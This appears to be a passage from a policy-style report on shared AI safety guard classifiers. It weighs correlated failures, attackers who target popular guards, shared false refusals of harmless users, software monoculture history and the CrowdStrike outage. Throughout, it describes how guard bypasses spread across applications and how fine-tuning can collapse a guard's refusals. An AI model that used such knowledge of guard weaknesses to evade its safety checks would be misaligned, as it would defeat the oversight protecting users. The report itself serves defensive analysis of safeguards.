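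Other platforms used newer guards. Cloudflare's new injection check uses Prompt Guard 2 instead of the flawed first version, and NVIDIA hosts Llama Guard 4. NVIDIA says on the model's page that it doesn't own or develop Llama Guard 4. A platform that relies on another company's guard can switch to a repaired one quickly, but it usually has to wait for the maker to produce it.

A document that lists an older guard version doesn't prove that anyone neglected a security flaw, because the document may be out of date or the newer version may not be better for every customer. Platforms also have good reason to upgrade carefully, since a version that causes more false alarms will affect every customer on the same day. A platform could reduce that risk by running both versions for a few weeks, so that customers can compare the verdicts before it retires the old one.

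## What a shared guard costs and what it gains

Applications that share a hosted guard all get its repairs at once, but they also fail together. The main argument against sharing is the risk of these joint failures, and the main argument for it is that many deployers could not build a good guard themselves.

### The same average, a wider spread

The simplest argument against a shared guard is that its copies fail together, and it is worse for many applications to fail at once than for the same number to fail at different times. The argument holds even if sharing doesn't make failure more likely.

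Suppose each of 100 applications has a 5% chance of a broken guard, meaning one that somebody can reliably get past. The expected number of applications with a broken guard is 5, whether each has its own guard or they all share one. But the actual number can be much further from 5 when they share. Its standard deviation is

separate guards: √(100 × 0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 2.2

one shared guard: 100 × √(0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 21.8

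If 100 applications use independent guards, between 1 and 9 of them have a broken guard about 97% of the time. If they all share one guard, there is a 95% chance that none of them has a broken guard and a 5% chance that all 100 do.

Most markets fall between these extremes. If different guards fail independently, the variance is proportional to the sum of their squared usage shares. The effective number of guards is the inverse of that sum, so the standard deviation is 21.8 divided by the square root of the effective number. The table assumes guards with equal shares.

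| Guards in use | Standard deviation | Chance that at least one is broken | Chance that all are broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.8 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 15.4 | 10% | 0.25% |
| 5 | 9.7 | 23% | 0.00003% |
| 100 | 2.2 | 99.4% | Practically zero |

If guards fail independently, going from one to five removes more than half of the spread, so a market can get much of the benefit without dozens of guards. But the evidence on joint misses suggests that real guards often fail together.

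The argument's second premise holds for some harms but not others. If criminals can defraud the customers of 100 shops in one weekend, all the shops will need help at once, and there may not be enough security specialists to help them. Five shops a week would be easier to handle. But someone who wants instructions for making a weapon needs only one application that will provide them. That person has a 5% chance of finding a broken guard if all the applications share one, and over a 99% chance if there are 100 independent guards. Using different guards can therefore make things worse when information does its damage once it gets out.

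### Attackers who notice market share

The calculation above gives every guard the same 5% chance of being broken. This is unrealistic if attackers prefer popular targets.

Suppose finding a bypass costs an attacker $2,000, and each application it opens is worth $100. The attacker would lose $1,900 on a guard used by one application, break even at 20 applications, and earn $8,000 at 100. A profit-seeking attacker would therefore target the widely shared guard and ignore the small ones. If the extra attention raised the shared guard's chance of being broken from 5% to 15%, the expected number of exposed applications would rise from 5 to 15 out of 100. Sharing would then increase the average harm as well as its spread.

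*Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (Schneider, 2008) makes the same point about software standards. A successful standard is widespread by definition, so attackers have a reason to invest in finding its flaws. The document reports on a workshop that Fred Schneider and Ken Birman, both of Cornell University, ran for the US Air Force.

Popularity also attracts people who want to fix the guard. Researchers get more attention for finding a flaw in Llama Guard than for finding one in a classifier that a single company uses, and Meta has more reason to respond. Whether a popular guard ends up safer depends on whether its popularity draws more effort from defenders or attackers, and on how long it takes for a reported flaw to be fixed and for deployers to install the fix. The nine-month wait for a replacement for Prompt Guard suggests that this process can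 be slow.

Using a guard with a small market share also does little to protect a company from an attacker who is targeting it specifically. Breaking a bank's own guard may be worth $2,000 of effort to such an attacker, even though nobody else uses that guard.

### When each deployer's best choice is bad for the group

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) uses the example of hiring to show that sharing an algorithm can do harm even without an attack or an unexpected shock.

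Two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool of candidates. Each ranks the candidates, and the firms then choose in random order, each taking its highest-ranked candidate still available. A firm can use its own human evaluator or buy an algorithm's ranking. The algorithm is more accurate, but it gives both firms the same ranking, whereas two human evaluators make their mistakes independently.

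If both firms use the algorithm, the firm that chooses second always gets the algorithm's second choice. With its own ranking, it would often get that ranking's first choice. Kleinberg and Raghavan's first condition is that, for two independent and equally accurate rankings π and σ,

E[π₁ − π₂ | π₁ ≠ σ₁] > 0

Here π₁ and π₂ are the true values of the candidates whom π ranks first and second. This condition means that when the two rankings disagree about the best candidate, each ranking's first choice is still better on average than its second. The other condition is that the firm choosing second does better when its competitor used a less accurate ranking, since that competitor is less likely to have taken the best person.

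When both conditions hold, for any level of human accuracy there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm should adopt whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither adopted it. If one firm alone goes back to its human evaluator, it loses accuracy and still faces a competitor with the algorithm. If both go back, each gains more from facing a weaker competitor than it loses in accuracy. The result resembles Braess's paradox, in which a new road makes every driver's trip slower.

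The loss can be small. In one example with three candidates, the firms' combined benefit from their hires is about 4% lower when both use the algorithm. In another, with three firms and four candidates, each firm's expected benefit falls from about 0.552 to 0.551. The effect depends on the kind of errors in the rankings. Under the common Plackett-Luce model, sharing does no harm. Under another model, with 15 candidates, a firm can do better with its competitor's ranking than with an equally accurate one of its own.

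Most of this mechanism doesn't carry over to guards, because two guards can block the same request, while two firms can't hire the same person. If a bank and a homework helper both switch to a more accurate guard, each misses fewer harmful requests, and neither application's switch harms the other. The total number of misses falls, as long as no attacker responds to their choices.

Individual and group interests can still conflict if a guard's popularity attracts attackers. Suppose each of 100 deployers can either build its own guard, which has a 12% chance of being broken, or use a shared one. The shared guard's chance of being broken is 4%, plus 0.1 percentage points for each deployer that uses it.

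| Deployers using the shared guard | Its chance of being broken | Expected applications with a broken guard |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | n/a | 12 |
| 40 | 8% | 10.4 |
| 80 | 12% | 12 |
| 100 | 14% | 14 |

The group does best with about 40 users. The 41st deployer to join cuts its own risk by 3.9 percentage points but adds 0.1 points to the risk of each of the other 40, or 4 points in total. It has no reason to consider the added risk to the others, so it joins, and more follow until there are 80 users and the shared guard no longer has an advantage. Deployers who could see these probabilities would stop there, but real deployers can't, and a platform that makes the shared guard its default could bring the number to 100, which is worse than having no shared guard.

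These numbers are invented, and the conclusion depends on how strongly attackers respond to a guard's popularity. If each additional user added only 0.02 percentage points, the shared guard's chance of being broken would be 6% with all 100 deployers on it, and everyone should use it. Nobody seems to have measured how much popularity attracts attacks on guards.

A good candidate whom one firm underrates may get a job at another, unless both use the same ranking. Similarly, a user whose harmless question one application refuses can try another, but this helps only if the second application's guard classifies the question differently.

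### The same false alarm in every application

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, call this kind of harm outcome homogenization: the extent to which particular people or groups get bad outcomes from every decision-maker they deal with. When every system fails the same person, the paper calls it a systemic failure. The measure for individuals is

H = share of people whom every system fails / product of the systems' failure rates

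A value of 1 means systemic failures are as common as they would be if the systems failed independently. For two guards, H is the same ratio as the error correlation defined earlier, but calculated over people instead of inputs.

Identical guards make H very high. Suppose a student asks a harmless question in three applications, and each one's guard wrongly flags 5% of such questions. If the guards are independent, all three applications refuse one question in 8,000. If they share a guard, all three refuse one in 20, and H is 400. The student gets the same number of refusals on average either way, but with a shared guard, a student refused by one application can't get an answer from the other two.

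Bommasani and colleagues also tested whether systems that are merely similar fail the same people. They trained models for different tasks, such as predicting whether a person had a job and whether the person had health insurance. The models either all learned from the same people's records or each learned from a separate sample drawn from the same source. Sharing records generally increased homogenization across three datasets and four types of model, with some exceptions. Average error rates were nearly identical in both arrangements, so comparing accuracy alone would not have revealed the difference.

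Sharing a base model had mixed effects. For images, models trained from scratch were more homogeneous than models built on CLIP, a widely used base model. The researchers had expected the opposite. They suggest that CLIP's much broader training data kept the later models from picking up oddities of the small dataset. For text, they compared three ways of adapting one base model, RoBERTa. Models that only added a simple classifier to the unchanged base were the most homogeneous. But models adapted with a method that could change only 0.08% of the base's parameters were about as homogeneous as those adapted with one that could change all of them.

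The text result is a reason not to judge how similar two guards are by how much of their base they share. NVIDIA changed a tiny part of Llama 3.1 to make its Nemotron guard, but a deployer can't predict from this how often the guard will repeat the mistakes of another Llama-based guard. Deployers can't predict that rate from the experiments either, because the experiments used credit records, census records, celebrity photos and ordinary text.

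Homogenization was also higher for individuals than for racial groups. A guard's maker could therefore report similar false alarm rates for every group and still overlook people whose way of writing gets them refused everywhere. Shared guards can also treat whole groups differently. Several guards readily flag mentions of transgender people, so someone who writes about being transgender may be flagged in application after application.

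How many false alarms users would share depends heavily on which guard most applications adopt. The rates below follow from Harsh and colleagues' results on 43,393 unsafe texts and 35,938 harmless ones.

| Guard | Unsafe texts missed | Harmless texts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 4B, "controversial" counted as unsafe | 16% | 46% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard 8B | 23% | 31% |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 31% | 25% |
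| Qwen3Guard 4B, "controversial" counted as safe | 53% | 7% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 67% | 11% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 75% | 7% |

An ordinary shop's customers would get far fewer false alarms than the table shows, because all the harmless texts come from a collection of toxic web text. About four fifths of them have toxicity scores only a little below the study's cutoff for "unsafe". The table is a better guide for people who often write near that cutoff, such as crime novelists or members of a support group. If every application used the first guard in the table, nearly half of their harmless texts near the cutoff would be refused everywhere.

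Deployers who share a checkpoint can still have very different false alarm rates, as the two Qwen3Guard rows show, so a user whom one application refuses may succeed at another. This variety requires almost nothing extra from deployers, but it doesn't make the guard any better at telling harmless texts from harmful ones.

### Languages that the shared guard handles badly

Weak language coverage could create the same pattern. A guard trained on very little Tagalog may flag harmless Tagalog messages or miss threats. If most applications in the Philippines use that guard, Tagalog speakers will get poor service or poor protection in all of them, while English speakers using the same applications notice nothing wrong.

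Published rankings give deployers little help with this. Harsh and colleagues tested only English texts, so a guard that did well in their comparison could do badly in Tagalog. They mention RabakBench, a set of safety tests for languages with little training data. Running the main open guards on tests like these, and reporting misses and false alarms separately for each language, would show whether another guard covers the gap or all of them share it. The tests should include support requests in the user's own language among their ordinary messages, since false alarms on such messages affect the most people.

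Sharing could also make a language gap easier to close. If 100 applications use one guard and its maker adds good Tagalog data, all 100 can benefit from a single training run, whereas with 100 separate guards each deployer would have to collect the data itself. But a maker with customers around the world may give a smaller language low priority, while a local company would put it first. With open weights, though, local developers can fine-tune the guard themselves, as the maker of the Vietnamese Prompt Guard did.

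### The case for sharing

The argument for a shared guard also has premises that can be checked, including that the shared guard is better than what most deployers would build and that testing it helps everyone who uses it. The argument is much stronger if many deployers would otherwise have no guard at all.

The first premise is very plausible for small companies, which can rarely match the training data behind the main open guards. OpenAI recommends gpt-oss-safeguard partly for developers who don't have enough samples to train a good classifier for each risk on their platform. The premise is weaker for large companies with plenty of labelled data.

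Ponak points out in *Welcoming Mistral's Shieldstral to the ROOST Model Community* that running costs often decide whether a company screens every message or only a sample. Shieldstral fits on a single consumer graphics card, and it can run on an ordinary processor if traffic is low. A guard that catches 60% of harmful messages and is cheap enough to run on all messages would catch more than one that catches 90% but can only screen half of them, since the second guard would catch 45% overall.

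ROOST, short for Robust Open Online Safety Tools, is the largest organised attempt to share such tools. Google, OpenAI, Roblox and Discord founded the nonprofit, which launched in February 2025 with $28 million in initial funding, according to ROOST. Platformer's *An overdue idea for making the internet safer just got the funding* reports that ROOST gives its partners free tools, and the partners agree to use them and contribute code back. Its projects include classifiers, tools for finding and reporting child sexual abuse material, and software for human moderators.

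There is some evidence that sharing saves money, but none yet for guards. ROOST's *Coop 1.0* reports that one company with tens of millions of users estimates it cut its yearly spending on safety tools by about 95% after switching to Coop, ROOST's free software for reviewing reported content. The supplier published this single customer's estimate, and Coop organises human review instead of classifying messages as a guard does. The savings from a guard would be different, because the deployer still has to pay for the hardware that runs it.

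Pooled testing is the benefit individual deployers would find hardest to get by themselves. In November 2026, ROOST announced an independent study of how accurately various tools detect child sexual abuse material, along with a practical guide to evaluating them. A small forum could not run such a study, but it can read the results. The same would be true of a thorough test of Llama Guard or Shieldstral.

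Pooled testing is less useful for the newest guards, however, because each deployer writes its own policy for them. Ponak explains that such a guard can score well on a safety benchmark because its built-in judgement happens to match the benchmark's rules, then make mistakes when a deployer's rules differ. A test under one company's policy is therefore only partial evidence of how the guard will work under another's. ROOST's community also collects well-written example policies for others to reuse, which could improve many deployers' policies but also give them the same gaps.

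### What deployers would do without it

The third premise, that many deployers would otherwise have no guard, can be decisive. Ponak says ROOST's model community exists so that no organisation has to choose between having no safety model and paying for one it can't inspect.

Suppose a shared guard misses 20% of harmful requests in normal times and everything while somebody has a bypass for it. A deployer's own guard would miss 40%, and an application with no guard misses 100%. If q is the share of the time that the shared guard is broken, its average miss rate is

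20% + 80% × q

If every deployer would otherwise build its own guard, sharing one gives a lower average miss rate as long as the shared guard is broken less than 25% of the time. If only 30 of 100 deployers would build a guard and the other 70 would go without, the average miss rate without sharing is 82%, and sharing gives a lower rate unless the shared guard is broken more than 77.5% of the time.

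This comparison exaggerates the damage from a broken guard because it treats every harmful request as if it used the bypass. Most people who send harmful requests will never hear of the bypass, so a guard with a known flaw can still stop careless users and impulsive teenagers. On average, then, sharing a guard is clearly better where deployers would otherwise have none. Critics of sharing have to rely on rare cases in which many applications fail together and do far more damage than the average suggests.

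Deployers can also share safety tools without all running the same one. By the summer of 2026, ROOST's model community offered gpt-oss-safeguard, Shieldstral, a text classifier called CoPE-B and a guard for suicide prevention from the Mila research institute, among others. A small deployer can therefore get a free guard without choosing the most popular one. Some community members run two kinds of model at different stages.

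ROOST's *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency* goes further and argues that closed systems concentrate risk. Open weights let outsiders find flaws and adapt the guard. But concentration depends on how many applications use each guard, so an open guard that became everyone's default would be just as concentrated as a closed one. ROOST also describes gpt-oss-safeguard as a permanent resource that nobody can withdraw. That permanence protects deployers if OpenAI loses interest, but it also means nobody can withdraw a flawed version, which is partly why repairs are slow.

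### The debate over software monocultures

Computer security experts had much the same argument about Windows in the 2000s. Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) warned in *CyberInsecurity* that Microsoft's dominance made society vulnerable to a single attack. At the time, Windows made up 94% of consumer operating systems sold in the United States. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that had opposed Microsoft in antitrust cases, published the report, although it says the researchers reached their conclusions independently.

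The report's central distinction is between redundancy and diversity. A backup machine helps when the main one breaks down at random, but not when an attack works on both. The report's examples are Nimda and Slammer, computer worms that spread quickly because nearly every machine they reached had the same flaws. The report proposes that no operating system should run on more than 50% of the machines in a critical industry or in government.

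The distinction applies to guards. A deployer that runs a second copy of Llama Guard in another data centre is safe from a power cut, but both copies will miss the same bypass. Worms are a weaker comparison, because a worm copies itself from one computer to the next, while somebody normally has to send a guard bypass to each application. That takes little work if the text is the same every time, but account checks and limits on how many messages a user can send can at least slow an attacker down.

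Bruce Schneier, one of the report's seven authors, later criticised its argument in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (Schneier, 2010). He notes that the Storm worm infected at most 10 million of more than a billion possible victims, because computers with the same software still had different settings, networks and antivirus programs. In the same way, an application's other defences limit the reach of a guard bypass. Schneier also thinks the report underestimated the downside of diversity, since experts can secure one system better than less skilled staff can secure two. He adds that two systems are little better than one, whereas South American farmers traditionally protected themselves by growing hundreds of potato varieties.

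That last point seems too strong for guards. In the example with 100 applications, a second independent guard cuts the chance that all of them fail together from 5% to 0.25%. Schneier is right if an attacker can easily find a bypass for each guard, because then the failures aren't independent. A handful of guards would protect well against accidental gaps, but much less well against an attacker willing to work through all of them.

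The Cornell workshop helps explain why both sides had good arguments. Schneider separates three ways of attacking a system:

| Attack exploits | Effect of everyone using the same system | Counterpart for guards |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes in how someone set up the software | Helps, because experts can set it up once | Wrong template, threshold or label name |
| Flaws in the software itself | Hurts, because every copy has them | A bypass of the guard's weights |
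| Trust between connected machines | Helps, because variety gives attackers more ways in | Several chatbots with access to the same data |

Setup mistakes, such as checking for a label that Prompt Guard 2 no longer returns, are a problem for guards. A platform with a competent team can get these details right for all its customers. The workshop's experts believed that setup mistakes were the main source of vulnerability at the time, but they had no data to confirm this, and there are no good figures for guards either.

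A company with several applications that reach the same data can be safer if they share one guard. Suppose an airline has three chatbots that can all read the same customer records, and each one's guard has a 10% chance of being broken. The chance that an attacker gets past at least one guard is 27% if the guards are independent, but 10% if the chatbots share one. Using different guards still helps when they are stacked in front of a single chatbot or protect unrelated companies.

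*The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (Birman and Schneider, 2009) concludes that a monoculture combined with automated diversity is a sensible defence. Automated diversity makes small random changes to each copy of a program, such as where it stores things in memory, without changing the job the program does. An attack that relies on exact memory locations then fails, often by crashing the program instead of taking it over.

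This seems unlikely to work for guards. Randomizing a program's memory layout leaves its correct behaviour alone, but a guard bypass exploits the guard's verdicts. Any change that stops the bypass must therefore change at least some verdicts, and it could create new mistakes elsewhere. The workshop report acknowledges a similar limit for ordinary software, where this kind of diversity can't stop attacks that exploit what an interface is designed to do. So Birman and Schneider's argument about setup carries over well to guards, but their proposed protection against software flaws does not.

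### The CrowdStrike failure

In July 2024, CrowdStrike's widely used software for detecting intrusions failed on millions of computers at once, without any attack. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that the company sent out an update for Windows machines at 04:09 UTC on July 19. A bug in its checking software had let faulty data through, and machines that loaded the data crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the update 78 minutes later, too late to prevent the crashes. Mac and Linux machines were unaffected.

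Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the CrowdStrike update hit 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Even so, airlines cancelled nearly 7,000 flights, and the failure disrupted hospitals, banks and emergency call centres, according to *The CrowdStrike Outage and Market-Driven Brittleness* (Raghavan and Schneier, 2024). Microsoft attributes the wide impact to CrowdStrike's use by many organisations that run critical services.

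The case supports several arguments against sharing. A defensive product can itself fail. Market share can also be a poor guide to harm. A failure in a guard with 1% of all deployments could still do great harm if that 1% included most hospitals. Companies whose backup computers ran the same software on Windows could lose the backups too, as Geer and colleagues' distinction between redundancy and diversity would predict.

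The Foundation for American Innovation's *Did Concentration Exacerbate the CrowdStrike Outage?* (2024) defends concentration by arguing that large security companies protect their customers from attacks every day, which gets less attention than a spectacular failure. It adds that having more vendors could mean more frequent failures. Both points are reasonable, but neither shows that the daily benefit outweighs the rare disaster. To show that, it would need to estimate how many attacks smaller, separate products would have let through.

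The most practical lesson may be to release updates in stages. Raghavan and Schneier argue that the failure would have been minor if CrowdStrike had sent the update to 1% of users first, then 10%, and then everyone. If it had stopped after the first step, about 85,000 machines would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. CrowdStrike already released new versions of its main software in stages, but it sent this type of update to everyone at once to respond quickly to new threats. It promised to stagger these updates too, and its *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024) reported in August that the company had added further deployment stages and checks. Customers can therefore keep a common supplier and still avoid some joint failures, but those who receive updates last will wait longer for protection.

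Deployers who run their own copy of an open guard already have some protection from this kind of failure because they upgrade slowly. Slow upgrades leave old flaws in place, but they also prevent a bad new version from reaching everyone in an hour. Users of a hosted guard don't have this protection.

A bad guard update could also be much harder to notice than CrowdStrike's, which crashed customers' computers within minutes. Customers will complain fairly soon if an update makes a guard flag too much, but if it makes the guard label nearly everything safe, the applications will seem to be working well. A platform that updates in stages would need to watch for a sudden drop in flagged messages and regularly test the guard on known harmful examples.

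Raghavan and Schneier blame the market for such failures, because a supplier pays only a fraction of what its mistakes cost everyone else. The Foundation for American Innovation replies that suppliers have reasons to be careful, since CrowdStrike's share price fell by a quarter and Delta Air Lines sought $500 million in damages from CrowdStrike and Microsoft. This pressure is probably weaker for open guards. Meta earns nothing directly from downloads of Prompt Guard and licenses it "as is". A platform that charges for screening could lose customers, but only if they can tell that the guard was at fault.

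Staged updates help only with flaws that a new version introduces. A bypass usually exploits a weakness that every copy has had since release, and the guard may have been running in all 100 applications for a year before someone finds that weakness.

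## What limits diversity across the industry

If every copy of a guard has had the same weakness since release, spreading applications over more guards helps only to the extent that those guards fail on different inputs. Guards from different companies can fail on the same inputs even if none of the companies copied from another.

### Hard inputs and the Eckhardt–Lee argument

In the 1980s, engineers hoped to make software for aircraft and nuclear reactors safer by having several teams write the same program separately, running all the versions at once, and taking the majority answer. The case for this method, called N-version programming, rested on the assumption that programs written independently also fail independently. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* why that assumption is usually too optimistic.

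Eckhardt and Lee considered all the programs that programmers might write for a job. For each input x, θ(x) is the share of those programs that fail on it, so θ measures how difficult the input is. Two programs picked at random both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, the chance of a joint failure is E[θ²]. Multiplying the two programs' average failure rates gives E[θ]², which is too low by the variance of θ. The two figures agree only if every input is equally difficult, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in most applications.

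The earlier example with easy and hard requests is a simple case of this. The gap can be wider when fewer attacks are hard. Suppose 90% of attacks are easy and a guard has a 0.05 chance of missing each one, while the other 10% are hard and it has a 0.6 chance of missing each one.

average miss rate: E[θ] = 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.105

both miss, if independent: E[θ]² = 0.105² ≈ 0.011

both miss, in fact: E[θ²] = 0.9 × 0.05² + 0.1 × 0.6² ≈ 0.038

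Two guards built by companies that have never spoken to each other would therefore fail together about 3.5 times as often as independence predicts. The hard tenth of the attacks accounts for 94% of the joint failures. More guards help less and less:

| Number of guards | All miss, if independent | All miss, with this mix of attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.5% | 10.5% |
| 2 | 1.1% | 3.8% |
| 3 | 0.12% | 2.2% |
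| 5 | 0.0013% | 0.78% |

Even these figures are too favourable if attackers know which attacks are hard to catch, because they will send only those. In a market with ten equally popular guards, the effective number of guards is ten, but a hard attack still gets past about six of them. Difficulty also depends on the attacker. The guard that Alotaibi and Ahmed tested let through 3% of the attempts from one automated attack and 19% from another.

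Majority voting can also make guards worse at catching hard attacks. If three guards vote, their miss rate on the easy attacks falls from 5% to 0.7%, but on the hard ones it rises from 60% to 65%, because each guard misses those more often than not. An application that blocks whatever any guard flags avoids this but raises more false alarms. Eckhardt and Lee give an example with programs that fail on average twice in 10,000 runs. Five voting versions would bring the failure rate below one in a billion if they failed independently, but it takes seventeen with the spread of difficulty that Eckhardt and Lee assume.

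The result is an average over randomly chosen pairs, so some pairs do better. Eckhardt and Lee point out that two particular programs may fail on entirely separate inputs. A deployer can look for such a pair by testing guards side by side, as with the earlier pair in which one guard was good at catching profanity and the other at catching violence, but nobody picks guards for the whole market this way.

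### The experiment with 27 programs

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Nine students at a university in Virginia and eighteen at one in California each wrote a program from the same specification. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted.

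Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on one million random test cases and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program. Six programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But on 1,255 tests, two or more programs failed together. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have produced only about 126 such tests, about a tenth as many. On two tests, eight programs failed at once. Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently at the 99% confidence level.

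The faults that several programs shared came from gaps in understanding that intelligent people easily have. Several students, for example, forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. A shared education doesn't explain these faults, since they turned up at both universities. One Virginia program and one California program failed together on 325 tests.

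Programs with the same mistake didn't always fail on the same tests. Four programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results when the computer rounds its numbers. This mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures in each program, but it made more than one of them fail on the same test only eight times. Two guard models could likewise make the same error about a topic and still fail on different prompts.

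Knight and Leveson warn that their result concerns one small program and may not extend to others. They conclude only that separate versions may add less reliability than the theory of independent failures predicts, not that they are useless. Guards are probably less independent than the students' programs, because the students started from only a specification, while guard makers often start from the same base models and public examples.

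Testing can also make separate products more alike. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* extends Eckhardt and Lee's model to programs whose makers keep fixing them, and examines how the fixes make each version more reliable but may make the versions less diverse. The same could happen to guards whose makers all rely on the same popular benchmarks.

### Many guards from one dataset

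Eckhardt and Lee took the difficulty of inputs as given. For a trained classifier, some of that difficulty comes from the training data. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) studied how much variety one dataset can provide.

In one model, a learner uses a single random dataset to produce k classifiers, one for each of k organisations. Each classifier has to be accurate by itself. The learner also aims to reduce the chance that all k classifiers get a given input x wrong to some small level γ. This chance is taken over the random draw of the data and any random choices during training.

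Their main negative result is that, in the worst case, any training method needs at least on the order of log(1/γ) times as much data to do this as one accurate classifier needs. The proof covers any number of classifiers k below 1/(2ε), where ε is the error rate allowed for each.

The shared data may lack a particular kind of attack. If that kind makes up one in 1,000 of the examples from which the dataset is drawn, the chance that a dataset of n examples contains none of it is 0.999ⁿ.

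| Examples in the dataset | Chance that this kind of attack is absent |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 37% |
| 3,000 | 5% |
| 5,000 | 0.7% |
| 7,000 | 0.09% |

If the attack is absent from the dataset, no guard trained on it gets any evidence that such text is harmful, however many guards a company trains. Only more data reduces the risk that the attack is missing. The logarithm appears because each tenfold reduction in that risk takes the same number of additional examples, about 2,300.

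The logarithm grows slowly, but the theorem assumes that the data and the later inputs are random samples from the same source. Attackers don't choose their inputs at random. An attacker who discovers which kind of attack is missing from the data can send only that kind. And if someone invents an attack after the makers have collected their data, adding more old data won't include it.

In another respect, the theorem is too pessimistic for guards. In the proof's construction, the examples a classifier has seen carry no information about the missing one. A real guard may recognise a new attack because it resembles an old one, or because the guard's base model was pretrained on relevant text.

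#### When training again helps

Some failures come from chance in the training process. Training again on the same data with fresh random seeds, the numbers that determine those chance elements, can then produce a classifier that gets the input right. Cohen and colleagues prove that, for at least a share 1 − √ρ of datasets,

chance that all k classifiers fail on x ≤ (2q + √ρ)ᵏ

Here q is the chance that a single trained classifier gets x wrong, and it must be below one half. The verdict on x changes with probability at most ρ when the seed stays the same but the dataset is a different one from the same source. With q = 0.05 and ρ = 0.01, the bound for three classifiers is 0.2³, or 0.8%, and it holds for at least 90% of datasets.

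When a guard model's verdict hardly depends on which dataset was drawn, that stability creates variety, because most of the remaining error must come from the seed, which is easy to change. Changing the seed does very little when the dataset itself is the problem.

Training methods this stable need a lot of data, and Cohen and colleagues consider splitting the data more practical in most cases. They draw on an earlier result for a simple setting in which some classifier of the chosen type fits the data perfectly. In that setting, when two classifiers are trained on separate halves of the data, the rate at which both fail on the same input shrinks faster in the worst case, as the data grows, than the error rate of one classifier trained on all of it. A guard maker could try this by training two checkpoints on separate halves of its data and giving each to half of its customers. Each guard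 would probably be somewhat less accurate than one trained on all the data.

A shared base model also limits diversity. Suppose a base model has a 20% chance of having a blind spot for a certain kind of request. Any guard built on it misses those requests 90% of the time if the blind spot exists and 5% of the time if it doesn't, which averages to 22%. If five companies each build on a different, independently trained base, the chance that all five guards miss a request is 0.22⁵, or 0.05%. If they share one base, it is about 12%. Cohen and colleagues note that repeating only the fine-tuning can't generally repair such a blind spot. The mathematics is the same as Eckhardt and Lee's, with the base model in place of the difficulty of the input.

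### The price of variety

Even when guards fail independently, using a variety of them means that some applications rely on a guard that is weaker than the best one. Suppose all applications use a guard that misses 10% of harmful requests, and half of them switch to one that misses 20%. The average miss rate rises to 15%, but a bypass for either guard now works on only half of the applications.

Whether splitting applications between two guards is worth it depends on how harm grows with the share of applications a bypass opens. If a bypass that opens every application does twice the harm of one that opens half, splitting gains nothing, because there are now two guards to break. Suppose instead that harm grows with the square of the share affected, for example because victims compete for the same few specialists.

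Let c be the yearly harm if guards missed every ordinary harmful request, and let B be the expected yearly harm from bypasses while every application uses the better guard. After half of the applications move to a second guard, each guard has as many bypasses a year as the single guard had before, so the total number doubles. Each bypass reaches half of the applications and does a quarter of the harm, so the expected yearly harm from bypasses falls to B/2.

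shared guard: 0.10c + B

two guards: 0.15c + B/2

Moving half of the applications is worthwhile if B/2 is greater than 0.05c, or equivalently, if B is greater than 0.10c. Since 0.10c is the total harm from the better guard's ordinary misses, the move is worthwhile under these assumptions only if bypasses do more harm in a year than those misses do.

Moving fewer applications is easier to justify. If a share s moves, the total harm is 0.10c(1 + s) + B((1 − s)² + s²), and the best share is

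s = 1/2 − 0.10c/(4B)

If bypasses and ordinary misses do equal harm, moving half of the applications leaves total harm unchanged, while moving a quarter reduces it by about 6%. Moving some applications reduces total harm once bypasses do half as much harm as ordinary misses.

The answer depends on the assumptions about bypasses. The last column below shows how large B must be, relative to the harm from ordinary misses, before moving half of the applications is worthwhile.

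| Assumption that changes | Bypass harm after the move | B must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% of B | 1.0 times |
| Attackers find no more bypasses in total than before | 25% of B | 0.7 times |
| The weaker guard has twice as many bypasses | 75% of B | 2.0 times |
| One bypass in ten works on both guards | 65% of B | 1.4 times |
| One bypass in three works on both guards | 100% of B | Never pays |
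| Harm is proportional to the share affected | 100% of B | Never pays |

The transfer rate matters most. Once a third of bypasses work on both guards, splitting the market doesn't reduce bypass harm and only adds ordinary misses. Nobody has measured B or c for guards, so we can't use the calculation to tell whether today's market has too little variety.

How much diversity raises the miss rate also depends on which second guard the applications move to. In Karne's test, gpt-oss-safeguard missed 44% of the requests that the protected model would answer. Moving half of its users to WildGuard would raise the average miss rate to 48%, while moving them to Llama Guard 3 would raise it to 69%. The industry can therefore diversify with little loss of protection only if it has several good guards.

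### Measures short of a new guard

Deployers who don't want to switch guards can differ from each other in several easier ways. Some change which inputs the guard gets wrong, while others only make it harder for an attacker to know what is running.

#### Private fine-tuning

Further training changes a guard's failures, sometimes for the better, as when Karne retrained Qwen3Guard. It can also ruin the guard. In *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) trained three guards on 2,000 harmless examples from a general instruction dataset, then tested each on 20 harmful prompts. Granite Guardian's refusals fell from 85% to zero, and WildGuard's from 35% to 5%. Llama Guard 3's internal separation between harmful and harmless prompts weakened but didn't disappear.

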